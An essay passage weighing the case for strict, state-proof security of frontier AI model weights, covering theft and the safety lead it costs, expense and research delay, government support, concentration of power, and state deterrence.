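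Supporters also argue that theft takes away time a developer could use for safety work. A developer with a four-month lead can spend two months on extra safety tests and still launch first. If a rival steals the finished model and immediately releases it or builds on it, the same tests could leave the developer two months behind. Sceptics can answer that security doesn't make a developer cautious, and that the developer may use its lead only to make more money. This objection is fair, so the argument is stronger if the developer has committed to using the time for safety.

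The most practical objections to strict security are its cost and the delay it causes. If it slowed a developer's research by 20 percent, the developer would lose a fifth of a month's progress every month. A rival that kept up its previous pace would erase a four-month lead in 20 months without stealing anything. Supporters respond that SL5 could apply only to the systems holding the most dangerous weights, so most researchers could work normally. That is plausible for a finished model but harder for one still in development, because researchers need to examine and change it.

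Governments could help with the expense. Gekker and colleagues recommend that governments invest in measures that individual companies can't justify commercially and share classified intelligence about threats. The harm to others in the example above is a good reason for such spending. But public money doesn't remove the delay, and taxpayers would be protecting the profits of very valuable companies along with everyone else's safety. A government could reasonably ask for independent inspections in return.

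Sceptics also worry about concentrated power. State-proof security would probably require help from intelligence agencies, and would let fewer employees and outside researchers see what the most capable models can do. A small group of executives and officials could then control systems that nobody else understands. Supporters point out that a theft wouldn't give the public this power either, since the thief would more likely be another government. Sceptics might still prefer two powerful governments with the same model to one that nobody can challenge, though the model could then leak from two places instead of one.

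Some security measures can limit the people in charge as well as outsiders. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced models prevent even the chief executive from getting around the rules on how staff may use those models. This would address part of the concern about power, but only if somebody independent could verify the controls. If executives can secretly change the controls, stronger security makes the problem worse.

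Finally, some sceptics think that a determined state will get in whatever a developer does. SL5 could still be worth having, even if it wouldn't protect a model that the state wanted above everything else. If better security forced a state to mount a top-priority operation, which can cost 100 times as much as a standard one, the state would probably attack fewer targets.

A government may also be able to discourage attempts at theft. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states as the top priority. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, deterrence lowers the probability of an attack, which a company usually can't do alone. But a government can't retaliate for a theft that nobody has noticed, so even deterrence requires developers to monitor their systems well enough to detect a theft and identify who was responsible.
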